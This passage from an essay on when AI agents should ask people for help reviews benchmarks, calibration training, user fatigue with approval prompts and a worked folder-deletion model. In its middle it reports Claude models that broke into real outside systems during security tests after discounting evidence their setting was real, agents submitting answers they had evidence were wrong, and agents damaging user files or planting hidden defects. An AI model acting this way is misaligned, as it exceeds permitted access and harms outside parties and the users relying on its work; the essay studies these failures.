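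| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The fourth column is recall and the fifth is precision. GPT-5.5, which was added later, did much better on software, where it solved 32% of the tasks and asked about 55% of the gaps. It solved 27% of the SQL tasks.

The scores are low partly because missing one gap is enough to fail a task. If an agent has a 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, and the chances are independent, it asks about all four in 14% of attempts. With three attempts per task, it would do this at least once on 36% of tasks, close to the 39.3% that Opus 4.6 solved in SQL.

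The two older GPT models failed mainly by not asking. An SQL task had about four gaps on average, but GPT-5.3-Codex asked 1.0 questions per task and GPT-5.4 asked 1.7. Trinh and colleagues had another language model sort more than 3,600 failures by cause. It classified 76% to 89% of the GPT models' reasoning failures in SQL as caused by wrong beliefs, and giving the models someone to ask made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per SQL task, but only about a third matched a gap.

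The agents usually had to start work before they could notice a gap. On SQL tasks, Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it had access to the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

The scoring puts broad questions at a disadvantage, though they can be useful. If a question didn't identify a particular gap, the agent got the reply "irrelevant question". Asking whether there was any reason to keep a folder might fail this test, even though it could reveal a court order. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents ask about gaps they can already describe.

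### Newer models

Agents have improved quickly at these tasks. In early December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 9.7%. These scores appear to be the percentage of all tasks that each model solved within three attempts. Opus 4.6 scored 24% in the original study, so the leaderboard figures are comparable with each other but not with the earlier table.

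Progress was uneven. GPT-5.5 scored 39.7%, its successor GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 32.3%, and GPT-6 Astra then rose to 65.3%. Weak programming ability no longer explains most of the failures. Claude Opus 5 scored 57.0% on HiL-Bench, but Scale Labs recorded a 99.4% success rate for it on another set of software tasks. The two tests use different tasks and tools, so the comparison is rough.

The newest models also vary greatly in how often they guess at facts they don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) reports a "hallucination rate": of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the share it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. In November 2025 the rate was 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, though it also gave the most correct answers. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which achieved the lower rate without losing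 accuracy. By late autumn the firm's figures ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A low rate alone is not enough, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. The scores of five models on both tests suggest that the rate is also a poor predictor of how well a model asks for help during a task.

| Model | Guesses when it lacks the answer | HiL-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
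| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 50.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 59.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 32.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol guessed the most and had the lowest HiL-Bench score, but there was no clear link between guessing and score among the other four models. GPT-6 Astra guessed far more often than Gemini 4 Argon and still scored slightly higher. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, the testers ran some of them at different settings, and the HiL-Bench score also depends on skill at the task. A developer therefore can't assume an agent that admits ignorance on a quiz will notice a missing requirement while it works.

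HiL-Bench also leaves out the hardest kind of gap. Its reviewers wanted realistic tasks with a fair chance of success, so they rejected any requirement that would not have occurred to a reasonable engineer. They would probably have rejected a court order that nothing on the server hints at. The rising scores show only that agents are getting better at noticing gaps that leave some trace.

### Training agents to ask and to expect failure

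Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model much smaller than the leading ones, to ask better questions, using 120 tasks of each type. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that matched a gap and lost 0.1 for each question that didn't or that repeated an earlier one. At the end of each task, it earned up to 1 more point, in proportion to the share of gaps it had asked about.

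Under these rewards, if a task has four gaps, a question that finds a new one earns 0.3 points at once and 0.25 at the end. Asking therefore raises the agent's expected reward whenever the question has more than about a 15% chance of finding a gap. To calculate VOI, the agent would have to know how much the missing detail matters, but here it doesn't, because the designer has already decided that every gap is worth finding.

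The researchers measured the result with a score that combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so its score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 14.5%. In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report that training raised the model's score on new tasks by 28 percentage points in SQL and 17 in software, and that the model also solved more tasks. A model trained only on SQL also asked better questions about software, and vice versa. They conclude that the model learned something general about when to ask. The test sets had only 30 tasks each, but the transfer makes it unlikely that the model had merely memorised which SQL details tend to be missing.

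Another approach is to train the estimates themselves. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that carries out household tasks in a text-based game. At each step, the model gives its next action and its confidence that the whole attempt will succeed. Training rewards the confidence $c$ according to the final outcome $Y$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

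$$r = 1-(c-Y)^2$$

If the real chance of success is $p$ and the model states a probability of $c$, the average reward is $1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$, which is highest when $c$ equals $p$. A model that succeeds 40% of the time gets an average reward of 0.51 if it always states 90%, and 0.76 if it always states 40%.

Hathidara combined this reward with others that kept the model from always stating extreme values. After training, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 42 percentage points to below 12, and the model completed as many tasks as before. The model also became better at ranking its own steps by how likely they were to end in success. A control model, rewarded only for completing tasks and for stating its confidence in the right format, improved much less.

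The model mostly learned which tasks were too hard for it. From its first step, it could often recognise a task it was going to fail, but it had much more trouble telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. All attempts at a task look identical at the start, so the agent can't tell them apart until they diverge. An agent trained this way to ask for help would ask about difficult types of task, but would often miss an unusual failure on an easy one.

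### When the agent has evidence and discounts it

Agents sometimes make confident errors even after seeing evidence against them. In one HiL-Bench task, the database notes warned that a column about economic resilience did not exist in the live version. GPT-5.4 used that column anyway to find people in "stable economic conditions". Claude Opus 4.6 more often recognised a problem and carried on. When it could ask questions, it had 20 SQL failures that involved pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information. In eight of them, it submitted an answer despite explicit evidence that the answer was wrong.

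Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) gives a more serious example. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to conceal it.

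The models had good reason to believe at first that they were in a simulation, since the testers had told them so. But suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, and then sees evidence that is 100 times as likely on a real system. By Bayes' rule, it should now believe there is about a 9% chance that the system is real. With a real company's computers at risk, a 9% chance is easily enough to justify a question. An agent that explains the evidence away as part of a realistic simulation stays near 99.9% and sees no reason to ask.

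The evidence was available in these cases, so developers can work on getting agents to use it, for example by training them on similar situations or having a separate monitor stop the agent when such evidence appears. Giving the agent more hypotheses would help less, because the testers' statement that this was a simulation already implied the alternative.

### Confidence that gives no warning

An agent's stated confidence can be too high on average, or it can be no higher for successes than for failures, and these problems need different remedies. A developer can correct the average using past results. Platt scaling, for example, fits a curve that converts each stated probability into the success rate that went with it. But this leaves the cases ranked in the same order, so it can't help the agent pick out the failures.

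Kaddour and colleagues found both problems in GPT-5.2-Codex. After reviewing finished code, it gave a successful attempt a higher estimated chance of success than a failed one only 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Telling it to look for bugs lowered its estimates by almost the same amount for good code (11 percentage points) as for bad code (12 points). Platt scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and success to 1 point, compared with 30 points after the instruction to look for bugs, but the estimates still barely distinguished successes from failures.

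For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the instruction lowered the estimates more for failed attempts than for successful ones, which suggests it brought out some real information about which attempts had failed. With only 100 tasks, though, those differences could be due to chance.

Doubt that appears during a task may be no more informative. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, and it fell slightly further on tasks where it succeeded. An agent that asked for help whenever its confidence dropped would have interrupted people as often on tasks it was going to complete as on tasks it was going to fail. Barkan and colleagues found that several Claude Sonnet models instead grew more confident as they worked, including on tasks they failed.

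A model can also be confidently wrong about a question it is able to answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) first found trivia questions that a model answered correctly in repeated tries. They then asked the same questions in a different setting, such as a message from a child with a school project, and collected the wrong answers. They measured the model's certainty in three ways, including the probability it gave to the first word of its answer, and for each measure set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers scored above the threshold.

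Methods that make a model decline to answer when it is uncertain missed many of these confident errors. The same questions tended to produce them in both of the settings that Simhi and colleagues tried, far more often than chance would explain. Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make the problem worse. In one version of Mistral, a model from 2024, about a fifth of the wrong answers had a probability of at least 50%. In the version trained to follow instructions, about a fifth had a probability of at least 90%. All the models were small by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to the latest models.

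A model's internal activity may contain signs of an error even when its stated confidence does not. In a later study, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to recognise confident errors from that activity. It did only modestly better, by 1–5%, than general methods for catching wrong answers, and it had to learn from examples of errors that the researchers labelled by checking the model's answers against an answer key.

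Every remedy that has worked so far depends on such labels. Platt scaling needs a record of which attempts failed, Hathidara's reward needs the final outcome, and the HiL-Bench training needed people to list the gaps. If staff check the agent's folders and find that 5% have no other copy, training can raise the agent's estimate from 0.01% to 5%. The agent will then start asking, but it will ask about all the folders that look alike, including the safe ones.

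The labels can also be wrong. If nobody misses the deleted records for years, every deletion is labeled a success in the training data, and the agent earns the highest reward by stating 100% confidence.

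## How many unnecessary questions each rule costs

An agent can't always tell a dangerous folder from a safe one, so a rule that makes it ask about the dangerous ones will usually make it ask about many safe ones too. Whether that is worth it depends on how often the agent is wrongly confident and how the person answering is affected by all the questions.

### The same 10,000 folders under each rule

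Suppose an agent has 10,000 old folders to clear and believes each has a 0.01% chance of being an only copy. On a healthy server, this is correct, and one folder is an only copy. On a failing server, 500 folders, or 5%, are only copies. As before, a safe deletion gains 10 points, deleting an only copy loses 1,000, and each question loses 1. The user always answers correctly. The agent applies what it learns from one answer to other folders only in the last row of the table.

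| Rule | Healthy: questions | Healthy: only copies deleted | Healthy: points | Failing: questions | Failing: only copies deleted | Failing: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own VOI | 0 | 1 | 98,990 | 0 | 500 | −405,000 |
| Minimax regret | 10,000 | 0 | 89,990 | 10,000 | 0 | 85,000 |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pessimism, β = 0.9999 | 50 | 0 | 450 | 50 | 0 | 425 |
| Error bound, ε = 0.01 | 10,000 | 0 | 89,990 | 10,000 | 0 | 85,000 |
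| Novelty | 200 | 0.7 | 99,090 | 340 | 350 | −255,340 |
| Random 1% check | 100 | 1 | 98,900 | 100 | 495 | −400,100 |
| Ask about the first 100, then decide | 199 | 1 | 98,801 | 9,941 | 3 | 82,128 |

On average, 9,999 of the minimax regret agent's questions are unnecessary on the healthy server and 9,500 on the failing one, measured against the VOI agent's plan to delete.

The results for pessimism and the error bound depend on settings that someone has to choose. The pessimistic agent defers on about one folder in 200 and leaves the rest alone, but with a β of 0.999 it would delete everything, like the VOI agent. The error-bound agent would also delete everything if ε were 0.0005 instead of 0.01. An agent that doubts its model or its goal still applies VOI, so it asks about every folder if its total estimate of the danger is at least 0.1%, and about none otherwise.

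In the novelty row's scenario, the backup log lacks an entry for 30% of only copies and 2% of other folders, and the agent asks about every missing entry. This agent beats the VOI agent even on the healthy server, because a missing entry there raises the chance that the folder is an only copy to about 0.15%, which makes a question worth 1.5 points. A VOI agent that knew the 30% and 2% figures would ask too. On the failing server, the novelty agent still deletes 350 only copies because their log entries look normal. The rule designed by Plaut and colleagues could do worse. If all missing entries looked alike to the agent, it would treat them as familiar and stop asking once the mentor had deleted one such folder, which would take about two questions on the failing server.

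In the last row, the agent asks about 100 folders chosen at random. If none is an only copy, it deletes the rest without asking. Otherwise it asks about all the rest. It finishes within 200 points of the VOI agent on the healthy server and within 3,000 points of the minimax regret agent on the failing one. But if the backups fail after those 100 questions, it will delete everything that remains. An agent that instead asks about a random 10% of folders throughout, and about every folder after it finds an only copy, guards against this. On average, that agent scores about 97,600 on the healthy server and 76,200 on the failing one.

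### When asking about everything pays

Asking about every folder instead of none loses 9,000 points on the healthy server and gains 490,000 on the failing one. If $p$ is the chance that the server is failing, asking pays when

$$490{,}000\,p > 9{,}000\,(1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad p > \frac{9{,}000}{499{,}000} \approx 1.8\%$$

If each question lost 5 points, the break-even would rise to 9.8%. Asking about the first 100 folders breaks even at about 0.04%, because it loses very little when the server is healthy.

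The agent is the wrong source for $p$ because it would estimate $p$ from the same beliefs that led it to 0.01%. If those beliefs are overconfident, its estimate of $p$ will probably also be too low.

Outside audits can estimate $p$. Suppose staff check random folders on 200 servers where agents were equally confident, and find that 10 of the servers are failing. That puts $p$ at about 5%, so asking is worthwhile. For a single server, a designer who starts with even odds needs 79 random checks that turn up no only copies to bring $p$ below 1.8%. That few checks are enough only because the example allows just two rates, 0.01% and 5%. If the rate could be anything, showing that it was below 0.1% would take the roughly 3,000 clean checks calculated for the error bound.

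### When the user stops reading

The table assumes that the user reads the last question as carefully as the first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused commands from a coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

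Those rates change the result of asking about every folder. The next table assumes that the user approves every safe deletion but catches only some of the dangerous ones.

| Only copies the user catches | Healthy server | Failing server | Asking beats deleting everything if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89,990 | 85,000 | 1.8% |
| 17% | 89,160 | −330,000 | 11.6% |
| 13.6% | 89,126 | −347,000 | 14.5% |
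| 5% | 89,040 | −390,000 | 39.9% |

At 5%, asking is never the best choice. A fully reliable answer is worth at most 9.9 points, so an answer from this user is worth at most about 0.5, which is less than the 1-point penalty for asking. The agent should delete everything if $p$ is below 19.6% and leave everything alone if it is higher.

The folder example may exaggerate the problem. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. They were also only approving commands, and people may think harder when asked whether another copy exists. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, though plans may also give people more to object to. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making an automatic checker the default. The checker blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, regardless of session length.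 It could spare people many questions, but those commands were clearly dangerous, and it might miss the deletion of a folder with a false backup record because that would look routine.

A similar but slower change occurs in code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of this change, but Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly.

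Some people respond to constant approval requests by switching them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the user had set the agent to proceed without approval. Some users said they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session. In 31 of the 105, the request showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often switching off approvals leads to damage.

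Attentive users also miss problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. Participants often missed the defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't expose them.

Even a useful question can make people less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing an apartment. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. The people who had answered questions spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to miss an error in a part of the task that a question had covered. The questions also led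 to better-tailored recommendations, so Zheng and colleagues can't say how much of the effect came from the questions alone.

This matters for unknown unknowns because the user may be the only one who knows about the court order. If the agent asks a sensible question about backups, the user may feel that it is handling the task well and so be less likely to mention the order.

### What a question costs besides one point

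A fixed penalty per question doesn't account for how annoying each question is. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026), two annotators compared pairs of conversations containing the same number of questions. They usually found a conversation more tiring when its questions were less worthwhile than the other's. Question length made little difference. If that holds more widely, the 9,999 unnecessary questions on the healthy server would each deserve a penalty of more than 1 point, and the few that matter would deserve a smaller one.

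Many of the questions agents currently ask add little. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents on computer tasks with simulated users, only 24% of 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, though some of these were confirmations the user had requested. The other 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Some questions did harm. In one task, an agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users named 2025 or 2026. The website had data only for 2024, so every attempt failed, while an agent given the original request succeeded without asking.

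Limiting an agent's questions reduces the demand on the user's attention but also loses some of the benefit of asking. In customer-service tasks with simulated users, Zhang and colleagues limited agents to between one and three questions per task, which reduced the demand on attention by 36–73%. The agents kept 86–94% of their total reward, but much of that reward didn't depend on asking. Of the reward that questions had added, they kept 80% with a limit of three questions and only 49% with a limit of one. A rule that compared each question's expected information with a threshold didn't reduce the demand on attention at all, but it measured how much the agent would learn about the user's needs, which isn't quite VOI.

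Other evidence suggests that some agents ask too few questions. In the coding sessions studied in *SWE-chat* (2026), Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users objected to or corrected its work after about 46% of prompts. Many of those corrections may have been about mistakes that no question would have prevented. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), allowing a moderate number of questions raised agents' success rate from about 15% to over 21%, but allowing more lowered it again.

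Questions can also delay an agent's work. *TraceLab* (2026) reports a median wait of 1.4 minutes for a person's next message in coding sessions, with one wait in ten longer than 20.6 minutes. At 1.4 minutes each, 10,000 questions asked one after another would take 233 hours. An agent can shorten this by grouping its questions or working on other folders while it waits. Delay is often tolerable, because only five of the 20 deployments that *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) studied in detail needed responses in real time. But an unanswered question can hold up a task indefinitely. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tested five programs that run agents and pass their requests to people, and four of them would wait for approval with no time limit.

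The penalty for asking also depends on who else is waiting. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person, with separate penalties for notifying the person, getting an answer and delaying a task. They prove that no policy that considers each task separately is always best, because one agent's question can delay another's. An agent with other work may also do better to ask early, since it can keep working while it waits. The same question about a folder might carry a penalty of 1 point on a quiet morning and 5 when six other agents need the same administrator, and the agent at the server may not know which applies.

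### Long-run rates and this week's questions

The formal guarantees mostly concern how often an agent asks over a very long time. They give little help to someone planning next week's work, who needs to know how many questions will arrive. Cohen and Hutter, for example, acknowledge that they have no finite bound on the number of questions their pessimistic agent asks.

Cohen and colleagues do give a limit for the cautious imitator. It applies to the sum, over the agent's whole life, of the cube of its probability of asking at each step. In their travel-agency test, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models start out equally likely. The test had 32,768 steps, so the limit would have allowed a question at every step. The agent actually asked about 487 questions.

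For the 2024 novelty algorithm, an operator can work out part of the number in advance. Plaut and colleagues have the agent ask at random with a fixed probability of

$$T^{-\frac{1}{4n+2}}$$

where $T$ is the number of cases and $n$ is how many numbers describe each one. For 10,000 folders described by one number, this is about 22%, or 2,200 questions. With five numbers it is about 66%, or 6,600 questions. Questions about unfamiliar folders come on top of these. The random questions also don't become rarer as the job goes on. The probability is lower only for a longer job, such as 10% for a million folders described by one number.

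A more useful figure is the share of cases that people must review to reach a chosen level of reliability. In their study of failed agent runs, Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. On 10,000 folders, that would be a difference of 960 reviews.

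### Measurements that would decide between the rules

The most important measurement is how often a confident agent is working on something like the failing server. If audits find a rate below 0.04%, even asking about just the first 100 folders isn't worthwhile. At higher rates it is, provided the failures are present from the start.

The case for asking by novelty depends on how many dangerous folders look unusual. If the user reads every question, the novelty rule does better on the failing server than asking about everything only if the log flags about 98% or more of the only copies there. But asking about everything could do worse if the user gets tired. For example, a user who answers all 340 novelty questions carefully might catch only 5% of the dangers when asked 10,000 questions. The novelty rule would then lose 350 only copies, and asking about everything would lose 475.

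Operators therefore need to know how quickly attention falls as questions accumulate. They could plant folders that users should recognise as only copies, secretly keep a spare of each, and count how many the users catch after ten questions, after 100 and after several weeks. With about 105 planted folders at each stage, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share caught from 17% to 5%. The planted folders would have to be rare and spread across many users, because someone who keeps finding them will start reading more carefully.
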